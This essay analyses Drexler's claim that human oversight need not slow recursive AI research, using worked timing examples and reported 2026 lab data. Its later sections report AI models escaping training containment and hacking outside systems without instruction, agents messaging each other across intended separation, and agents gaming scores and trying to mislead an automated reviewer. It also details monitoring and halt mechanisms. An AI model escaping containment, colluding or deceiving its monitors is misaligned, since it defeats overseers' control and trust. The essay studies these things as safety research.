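# Drexler's Claim That Human Oversight Need Not Slow Recursive AI Improvement

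## The claim and Drexler's argument for it

AI laboratories already use AI systems for part of their own research, such as writing code, searching for better designs, and tuning other systems. As these systems take over more of the work, each round of research yields better tools for the next, and progress could become very fast. People would then be the slow part of the process. Many who write about AI safety worry that developers racing each other would drop human checks to save time, just when the research most needs oversight.

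K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) answers this worry in section 24, whose title states his conclusion: "Human oversight need not impede fast, recursive AI technology improvement". Drexler, an engineer with a background in nanotechnology, wrote the 210-page report at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. He argues that people can set the aims of research and watch it for danger from outside its working cycle without slowing it down, so a developer could have both speed and oversight. The section is barely three pages long and relies on a picture of AI development that Drexler builds up over the rest of the report.

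### Research without a self-improving machine

Earlier writers on very fast AI progress mostly began by considering a single machine. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." He recognized that the machine might not be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later authors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explored at length the dangers of an agent that keeps rewriting itself.

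In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general machine intelligence is a growing collection of task-focused systems. Each provides a service, meaning that it delivers a bounded result for a client, using bounded resources in bounded time. His favourite example is translation, which takes in text and produces text. A very good translator may need to know a lot of history and chemistry without having any aims in the wider world. The collection is comprehensive because building a new AI system is also a task, so it can include services that build services.

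If advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, they also let people automate AI research bit by bit, because the parts of that research not yet automated are human tasks. In Drexler's argument, this leads to fast progress. When he wrote, a few pieces were already in place, such as systems that searched for better neural network designs or training algorithms. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory, telling him that the laborious job of choosing hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training starts, would always need human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method did the job better than people.

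In recursive technology improvement, AI tools speed up AI research, which produces better tools for the next round. The recursion happens in the research loop, and no single system rewrites itself. This loop is the repeated cycle of proposing, building and testing basic AI technology, by which Drexler means algorithms, architectures, training methods and research tools. He often calls the process "asymptotically" recursive, meaning that automation keeps growing in scope and skill towards some arbitrary limit. In the London talk, he conceded that he was probably abusing the word "asymptotically".

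Spreading AI research over many systems helps oversight because people can inspect what each system passes on, including candidate designs to be trained, test results, and finished components for users. An agent that improves itself is both developer and product, so these exchanges are hidden inside it. Inspecting them doesn't require understanding the inner workings of any one system, which Drexler assumes people often cannot do, since deep learning is opaque and may stay so.

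### The argument step by step

Section 24 is compressed, and its argument is easier to judge laid out in order.

1. Basic AI technology differs from applications. Researchers who improve a training algorithm make something that other researchers use, and the improvement feeds back into the loop. Developers who build a medical adviser or a delivery robot take products of the loop and work on them outside it. The loop itself therefore need not have direct effects on the world.
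2. People can be involved in research in different ways. Participation is human action inside the loop, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives for the research and assessing its results. Monitoring means observing the research so that people can intervene for safety.
3. Guidance and monitoring work from outside the loop. Guidance reaches the research as feedback, which helps to train the systems that do the research or helps a managing system to put resources where they pay off. Monitoring lets people step in before the products of the research do harm.
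4. Since the loop does not have to pass through guidance or monitoring, neither need delay it. Developers can cut participation for the sake of speed and still keep the human roles on which safety may depend.

The distinction between basic technology and applications is there to take the original worry apart. People who fear that human involvement will slow recursive improvement have basic research in mind. People who fear the harm that AI might do are mostly thinking of applications. Drexler objects to running these together, as if the same hours of human attention both made AI safe and made research slow. (Critics dispute that basic research stays so far from the world.)

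One kind of project Drexler cites is an automated search for better neural network designs. A program proposes a design, trains a small network based on it, scores the network, and uses the score to choose the next design. Suppose it tests a few hundred designs a day. A researcher who reviews every design before training starts is participating. The search can't continue until she has done each review, so it stops whenever she is away, including at night and over the weekend.

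Now suppose she chooses the goal instead, such as networks that translate well on a cheap phone, and leaves the search alone for a month. She tries the best designs in a real translation app, finds them weak on long sentences, and adds long sentences to the scoring test. She has guided the search without pausing it. Meanwhile, a colleague monitors the things Drexler lists: information flows, the allocation of resources, and the capabilities of the components the search delivers. If the search starts to use far more computing power than its budget allows, or a finished network has abilities that no translator needs, he can keep the design out of any product or stop the search. His monitoring delays the search only if he stops it.

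One person could do all of these jobs in a single week, but the jobs differ in whether the next cycle has to wait for that person. Approving each step makes the next cycle wait, so it counts as participation, even if it feels like supervision to the person doing it. Drexler never claims that people could approve every step of a fast research process without slowing it down, and his definitions imply that they could not.

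Drexler calls human participation in the loop optional but says it can be a contribution. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations, and even the choice of what an automated search should cover, to depend on human insight for some time. A researcher who supplies an idea that the program would never have reached speeds up the loop. Over the longer run he expected human work to move from technical implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating performance, or, in the terms of section 24, from participation to guidance. He has since given guidance more weight. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that once automation has made most projects feasible, people will still have to decide what to build first. He would put scientific tools and medical advances ahead of anything that further weakens biosecurity.

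Drexler's conclusion is close to true by definition if guidance and monitoring cover only what people can do without making the loop wait. His more substantive suggestion is that these roles are enough for people who no longer act inside the loop to steer it and catch trouble. He gives his main reason in section 11 of the report, where he writes that the outputs of basic research are building blocks that need not affect the world directly, so basic research needs minimal human intervention. That premise is much stronger than any claim about people's place in the process. Without it, a reader could accept every definition in section 24 and still doubt that the research would be safe.

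### What Drexler does not claim

Drexler argues that research can be organised so that oversight need not slow it, but he does not predict that laboratories will organise it that way. A company could accept every step of his argument and still dismiss its monitors, to save their salaries or because it disliked their findings. If he is right, though, the company could not say that competitors' speed had forced it to do so. His conclusion is also conditional on fully recursive improvement becoming "both feasible and desirable", and he does not argue in section 24 that it would be desirable. He is less careful early in the report, where he writes of AI development at a pace that, "while readily controlled, has no obvious limits". His argument in section 24 does not justify the word "readily".

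Drexler also says little about what monitors should look for. He gives a short list of things to observe, but puts the nature of possible misbehaviour, and the monitoring and intervention it would require, outside the scope of the discussion. He presumes that the experience and safety research of the time will inform policy. This is a lot to leave out of an argument about safety, though it fits his general view that the AI community can best decide on control measures as circumstances arise.

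Other parts of the report suggest what Drexler had in mind. One proposal is to watch which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called on services for synthesising neurotoxins, that could set off a warning without anyone having to understand its internal workings. Drexler expects AI systems to do much of this monitoring, acting as critics and monitors of comparable ability to the systems they check. He argues at length that they need not collude with those systems. So "human oversight" in his sense does not require a person to read everything, which would be impractical if the research ran at machine speed.

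Drexler's claim about speed covers only the building blocks, not applications. He accepts that many applications will need extensive human involvement over many rounds of development. He does not count this as a delay caused by oversight, because finding out what people want is part of making something that serves them. A design system, for example, has to learn what its client wants. In biomedical research, his test case, law and institutional rules already require human oversight of clinical work, and he regards that oversight as part of the task. A better training method might be developed in an afternoon, but a hospital system that used it would still take as long as its doctors, patients and regulators needed. Even then, he warns, giving people what they think they want can turn out badly, as with junk food and viral news.

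In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes how he would organise consequential projects of this sort. Competing AI systems draw up plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded pieces of the work, and others assess the results. The work does wait for people to choose, but Drexler thinks the delay is acceptable. He had already argued in section 27 of the 2019 report that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines.

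### How early readers understood it

The first people to summarise the report disagreed about where humans fit in Drexler's account. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) wrote that any unacceptable delays from having a human in the loop would occur only in deployed applications, where people expect human involvement and have an economic reason to want it. Basic research could go on improving "autonomously without a human in the loop", he wrote, and an intelligence explosion was still possible.

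Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), described the same model and wrote that services could recursively improve AI technologies "but usually with humans in the loop". He compared this to the way science lets people build better tools, which they then use to do better science. Ngo had not yet read Shah's summary when he wrote his own.

Ngo and Shah had both been in touch with Drexler, so a simple misreading by one of them probably doesn't explain why their summaries differ. Ngo had talked with Drexler several times and changed his summary in response to Drexler's comments on drafts. Shah, who read the report three or four times because he found it hard to follow, exchanged emails with Drexler after publishing. By Shah's short account, that exchange centered on whether AI systems would stay modular and whether tightly integrated ones would pursue long-term goals,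 not on the role of people. The summaries probably differ because "in the loop" is too imprecise for Drexler's claim. Shah describes research without human participation, which section 24 allows, but leaves out the guidance and monitoring that are supposed to accompany it. Ngo covers basic technology and applications in one sentence, and his "usually" is about right for applications and for the period in which human insight still matters. Neither sentence includes section 24's main point, that people might be outside the loop and still in charge of it.

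*Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, which is based on a 2017 version of the text, states the claim more strongly than the published version does. It reports Drexler as holding that human oversight is compatible with recursive improvement and "isn't crowded out by competitive pressures". The published section 24 argues that the two are compatible, but does not predict that competition will leave oversight alone.

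In 2023, after large language models had changed the field, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. For most of the sections he discussed, he could name developments that supported or counted against him. He restated section 24 almost unchanged: guidance and safety monitoring can take place outside the core development loops, less participation need not make basic research less safe, and automating applications brings different risks. He had no evidence to add because the argument concerns strongly recursive basic research, which did not yet exist. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler places AI research in the "early stages" of such a process and describes its feedback as "human-mediated". The people who mediate it are participants in his sense of the word, so the loop he was describing still included them.

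## What oversight costs in time

Drexler gives no figures for the time his arrangement would save. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows where the saving comes from and how a laboratory could lose it.

### Approval inside the loop, oversight alongside it

Suppose one cycle of research takes ten days. Researchers spend w = 8 days proposing, building and testing something, and a reviewer spends h = 2 days examining the result and deciding whether the next cycle may begin. Automation then makes the researchers' work s = 10 times faster, but the reviewer's pace stays the same.

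If the next cycle has to wait for her approval, each cycle now takes w/s + h = 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days. The speed-up is the length of the old cycle divided by the length of the new one:

(w + h) / (w/s + h) = 10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6

So research that runs ten times faster makes the whole process less than four times faster. Better AI would not help much, because even if the research took no time, the reviewer would still need her two of the original ten days, which limits the speed-up to five times. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, by which the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can become.

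If the reviewer works alongside the research, she still spends two days on each result, but the next cycle doesn't wait for her. A cycle then takes 0.8 days and the speed-up is 10/0.8 = 12.5, which is more than ten because the wait for approval is also gone.

Monitors also have to be able to stop the research, and halts add time. If a fraction p of cycles leads to a halt of d days, the average cycle grows by p × d days. A five-day halt in one of every 50 cycles adds a tenth of a day to the average and reduces the speed-up to 11.1. The same halt in one of every five cycles adds a day and reduces the speed-up to 5.6. In two of every five cycles, it would add two days, making oversight alongside the loop as slow as approval inside it.

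Halts matter more as research gets faster:

| Arrangement | Speed-up when research is 10 times faster | Speed-up when research is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every new cycle | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Oversight alongside, no halts | 12.5 | 125 |
| Oversight alongside, a five-day halt in 1 of 50 cycles | 11.1 | 56 |
| Oversight alongside, a five-day halt in 1 of 5 cycles | 5.6 | 9.3 |

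At a hundred times the old speed, 50 cycles take four days, so a five-day halt leaves the laboratory idle for longer than it has been working. This assumes that problems occur once every fixed number of cycles, at any speed. If they occurred once every fixed number of months instead, halts would take up the same share of time however fast the research went. Drexler doesn't discuss which is more likely. His claim that oversight need not slow research is therefore secure for monitoring but much less so for intervention, and a developer in a hurry could object to halts even if monitoring caused no delay.

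### Review lag

When human review happens outside the research loop, it doesn't delay the next cycle, but other work builds on a result before the reviewer sees it. Review lag is the number of cycles completed before a person has examined an earlier result. If review takes two days and a cycle takes 0.8 days, the lag is 2/0.8 = 2.5 cycles. At a hundred times the old speed, a cycle takes 0.08 days and the lag is 25 cycles.

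In calendar time the lag is two days in both cases. If the reviewer finds a fault, the laboratory can go back to the faulty result and lose about two days of work, plus however long the halt lasts. Requiring approval first would have added two days to every cycle, faulty or not, so reviewing afterward is better for speed. But it means that more and more research rests on results nobody has looked at. The danger depends on what the research could do in the meantime.

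The figure of 2.5 cycles also assumes enough reviewers. One person who reads every result in order falls further behind each week. In 100 days at ten times the old speed, the research completes 125 cycles and she examines 50. Keeping the lag steady would take two or three people working in parallel, or 25 if the research ran at a hundred times the old speed. If she instead picked up the newest result whenever she was free, she would see two cycles in five at the lower speed and one in 25 at the higher. Drexler proposes having AI systems do much of the monitoring, so that people could spend their two days on the results that look suspicious. People would then depend on those systems to pick out the right results.

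### When research waits for computers

In the example so far, automation speeds up all eight days of research, but AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If five of the eight days are computing time, making the remaining work ten times faster shortens it from three days to 0.3. A cycle then takes 5.3 days without approval and 7.3 days with it, so approval makes the cycle 38% longer, whereas in the first version it made the cycle three and a half times as long.

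Oversight could slow a laboratory even less if it runs many projects on the same machines. While one project waits for a reviewer, the machines can run another. The waiting project finishes later, but the laboratory runs as many experiments as it would without the review.

In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its own research, shows that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI doesn't show that the substitute work was equally valuable, and Astra itself presumably fell behind, so the figures are better evidence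 of how much computing power went unused than of how much progress was lost.

Computing power may not remain such a constraint. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether fully automated AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. The two main obstacles they examine are that limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run in parallel, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. They think both have plausible workarounds, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Based on estimates for large language models, they assume that efficiency doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a four-month training run would take one month a year later on the same machines. Developers could instead use the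 gain to train a larger system, and the run would then take as long as before. Forethought notes that companies do both.

If experiments do get shorter, approval again becomes a large delay relative to the rest of the cycle. If the five days of computing time in the example are halved, a two-day approval adds 71% to the cycle, up from 38%. A laboratory that can tolerate the delay of approving every step today may find that the same practice slows its work much more in a few years, even if its reviewers are no slower.

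Drexler's later account of AI research is consistent with this. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of automatic differentiation, software that calculates how each setting in a neural network should change during training. Researchers used to derive these calculations by hand for each family of models, and automating them helped open the field to many more people. Drexler also describes methods of choosing hyperparameters that often need a tenth of the computation of a simple search through all the combinations. But he thinks relaxing one bottleneck brings only "incremental change", whereas breaking all of them would be a revolution. Human approval is one such bottleneck. Removing it saves little time while researchers are still waiting for computations to finish, but would save much more once those waits are gone.

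Ajeya Cotra has put rough numbers on the balance between labour and computing power. She works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but took no part in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That study found that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from this to how much faster the researchers must have become:

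1. Capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the algorithms that make good use of it. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, their improvement must have sped up by more than the overall doubling. She takes a factor of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, multiplying labour by some factor speeds up discovery only by the square root of that factor. The researchers must therefore have become four to nine times faster.
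3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She suggests that the true figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of around twelve for themselves. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the second step relies on a deliberately simple model. Within that model, a review requirement that made researchers a fifth slower would delay the discovery of better algorithms by about a tenth. That delay still matters, but it is much smaller than it would be in a process where review was the only thing to wait for.

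### Where people stand in AI research now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how much of their research AI now does. In November, OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, complete tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents did so in October for 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring a training run here probably means mostly keeping it going, which is different from Drexler's monitoring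 for safety.

These rates are less reliable than they look. The time bands are estimates of how long a person would need. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the ones it counted, the September figures are too high.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its researchers needed less help from one another. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Yet people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas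 and results to pursue. OpenAI's summary in November was that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

Setting priorities is guidance in Drexler's sense. Rescuing an agent halfway through a task is participation, and so is choosing which result to pursue if the next experiment has to wait for the choice. OpenAI's researchers still do both.

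Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thinks was somewhat too high.

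One of the company's experiments gave people much the same role that Drexler gives them in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, where they decide what to pursue first. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The case was favourable because the problem had a clear score that people could fix in advance, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

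Much research has no such score, and human judgement still matters more there. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that removed its researchers from these decisions would finish each cycle sooner but might waste more cycles. In the example, two days of human thought would save time overall if they prevented eight days of useless work.

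The clearest case of people slowing things down is code review. Anthropic reports that human review has become "a new bottleneck" as its staff push more code around the organisation, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. As in the first version of the worked example, writing got much faster while checking did not. An automated reviewer now also reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

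Automated review can also save time, though Drexler's division between inside and outside the loop can obscure this. Approval can stay in the loop if it becomes fast enough. If a machine cut the two-day approval in the example to a fifth of a day, the speed-up would be 10/(0.8 + 0.2) = 10, and every step would still be checked before the next began, though no longer by a human. The bugs in Anthropic's test had all got past the company's engineers, so the result suggests that the tool is a useful addition to their checks. It doesn't show whether the tool would also catch the mistakes that engineers already find.

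People still take part in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in places they limit its speed, though other things limit it too. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says that computing power may matter more as other constraints ease. Anthropic expects that if AI systems built their successors entirely by themselves, the pace would depend on computing power and on how fast the systems found more efficient methods. People would then mostly move to oversight and verification, much as Drexler predicted.

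It is harder to say how much faster today's research would go without people in the loop. METR's team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This suggests that human review does not yet put a hard limit on the pace of research. The estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the study's analysis of particular bottlenecks, which is where an outsider would look for the share of the delay that comes from people.

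## Whether people outside the loop can keep research safe

If a reviewer finds a fault two days late, with 25 newer results built on it, the laboratory loses some work. Nobody is in danger, provided that none of those results affected anything outside the laboratory in the meantime. Drexler relies on that condition being met. In his account, the research loop need not affect the world directly, so harm would come through the products that leave it, and people can check those products before release.

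### When the research tool is also the product

Drexler's assumption fit many systems in 2019. A program that searches for better network designs takes in test scores and outputs designs, so if it runs unsupervised overnight, it will probably do nothing worse than waste electricity.

Large language models fit the assumption badly. The same model can write code for training its successor, undergo further training itself, and then reach customers as a chatbot or coding assistant, so there is no single point at which people can check what leaves research. A model that helps AI researchers also has to write software and operate computers, and those skills help it break into computers. Laboratories teach some of these skills through reinforcement learning in which the model uses tools, so a training run can contain a great many actions. Whether those actions affect anything outside the laboratory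 depends on what the training machines are connected to.

Drexler recognised part of this in 2023, when he wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them. Language models also "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a general agent would have to be more complex than a set of services. He warned that these models, because they can imitate many kinds of people, could readily act out the worst behaviour people feared from AI agents.

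Drexler still kept most of his position. He argued that generality helps specialisation because developers can adapt one broad model to a narrow job through further training or instructions. He also thought a single powerful agent was riskier and harder to build than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. But giving a general model a narrow job mainly changes what it usually does, and many of its other abilities remain. Drexler was also reassured that models could learn so much with relatively little practice in acting, because he considered extensive, general reinforcement learning more hazardous. By 2026, OpenAI was planning reinforcement-learning runs that it then held back for safety reasons.

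Drexler's claim is still defensible because he wrote only that research loops "need not" be linked to the world. A laboratory could still build the separation that general models no longer provide by default, though OpenAI found in 2026 that this takes a lot of work.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were also hacked. A research model that OpenAI had no plans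 to release was mainly responsible, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Checks limited to finished products would not have covered that model.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also widened its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

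This monitoring doesn't make research wait for a person, but it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which could slow research where computing power is scarce.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, when it gained limited access to the real internet and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It abandoned further training of the model involved and planned a fresh run.

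In a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption, a practical form of Drexler's premise, was false. OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Monitoring did detect the attempt, but the alert didn't stop the model.

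At least one of OpenAI's subsequent measures doesn't fit any of Drexler's three kinds of human involvement. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, in an attempt to make Drexler's premise true by engineering. This is closest to guidance, because people set the restriction from outside and research cycles don't wait for them. But guidance in Drexler's sense gives research an aim, whereas isolation limits what research can reach.

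OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack these barriers, which is a form of monitoring. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. A laboratory evidently has to keep checking the separation after building it.

The central halt is also part of monitoring because it lets people intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop, as 日本時事新聞 explains, and output also stops if Control Room itself fails. The system addresses the failure that let the September run continue for two and a half hours. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, but the job should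 stop automatically if monitoring detects an internet connection.

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, as set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The review before release is outside the research loop, but the one before staff use can be part of it. Once a model passes that review, employees can use it for everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. If that work is AI research, the model becomes a tool for the next round of research, which has to wait for the review. The reviewers then take part in the loop, but only once per model, not at every experiment. Researchers can use the model in isolation before the review, which reduces the delay.

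OpenAI proposes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. This requirement is plainly a form of participation in the loop. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

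The September case gives Drexler some support. A person knew of the breach within 18 minutes, although nobody had been approving the run step by step. OpenAI then resumed training with its research better separated from the outside world, so a laboratory can at least improve separation. But the trouble arose inside the loop, and people could respond only after a model had acted outside the laboratory. Late review does little harm when the laboratory can discard the faulty work, but it can't undo an intrusion into another company's systems in the same way. OpenAI's response included a checkpoint inside the loop, which is the kind of human involvement Drexler considers optional.

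### Guidance where success can be scored

AI safety research is becoming automated, which gives some evidence on whether people can steer research from outside the loop. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier attempts, propose a method, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and receive a score.

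People guided the work mainly through the scoring. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so the agents had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given 60%. A method was also disqualified if it caused a significant drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

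For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

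Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well. What people chose to measure mattered more, because agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't find improvements that generalised. In this study, people outside the loop could contribute more by designing good tests than by suggesting where to start.

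The study also included an early version of the recursive process Drexler has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to reduce all ten failures at once in an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two models were almost equally safe overall.

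A monitor that examined the records afterwards found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods the study reported came from the detected cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

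All this guidance depended on having a score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, such as finding information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people with flawed judgement may miss the systems' errors.

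Human guidance can keep up with very fast research most easily where people can test for success. People can write a good test once, and agents can use it hundreds of times without consulting them. Without such a test, someone has to judge the work case by case, which takes longer and may let mistakes through.

Scores also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is much like the guidance Drexler describes, in which experience in use feeds back into research. But people could write the new tests only after the model had failed in real use.

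### Whether the safety tools arrive in time

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raised a related problem in a 2019 comment on Ngo's post about CAIS. He argued that many services that reduce risk seem to need broad general reasoning, while many that increase it only have to solve technical problems, so the dangerous services would probably arrive first. Ngo called this a good point and withdrew his closing suggestion that people look for ways to make CAIS more likely.

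Shah was more optimistic. In the discussion below his summary of Drexler's report, he suggested building services to assess how disruptive a new technology would be, or to find people's blind spots. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build them. He argued that there is little past data to train on, and that a system general enough to manage without it would arrive after AI had already created many risky technologies. Shah admitted that he had no detailed answer and was relying on the general trend of AI taking on increasingly complex tasks. He agreed with Wei Dai's reply that crucial safety services might depend on many simpler ones, and that it would be hard to restrict access to those in the meantime.

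Events in 2026 partly support Wei Dai. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it was still strengthening the environments in which it trained and tested its models. Chen and colleagues also warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need much longer to find out whether a fix worked.

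Yet AI agents can already help reduce some risks. They can find fixes for measurable failures and test OpenAI's containment, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. These jobs are largely technical, and people can check the results. Open-ended safety research is closer to the general reasoning Wei Dai had in mind, and the agents' success with measurable failures doesn't show that they could do such research.

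Drexler's remedy is to have AI systems check one another. This would answer Wei Dai's objection wherever a dangerous ability is also useful for defence. A model that can break into computers, for example, can look for weaknesses in a laboratory's own systems before another model exploits them.

The critics must not collude with the systems they check, and in section 20 Drexler describes how to make collusion difficult. The systems should differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles, with some competing to propose solutions and others competing to find flaws. The critics should also have no memory of earlier interactions, which makes it harder to build up cooperation over time.

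Current practice meets these conditions only in part. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the research agents and the monitor that approved their code had different roles, but both used Claude Opus 4.8, so they had little of the diversity Drexler recommends. Separation isn't easy to enforce either. During the July incident, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart left messages for one another, according to 日本時事新聞. Human and AI monitors can both miss things, so a laboratory still needs containment that works when they do.

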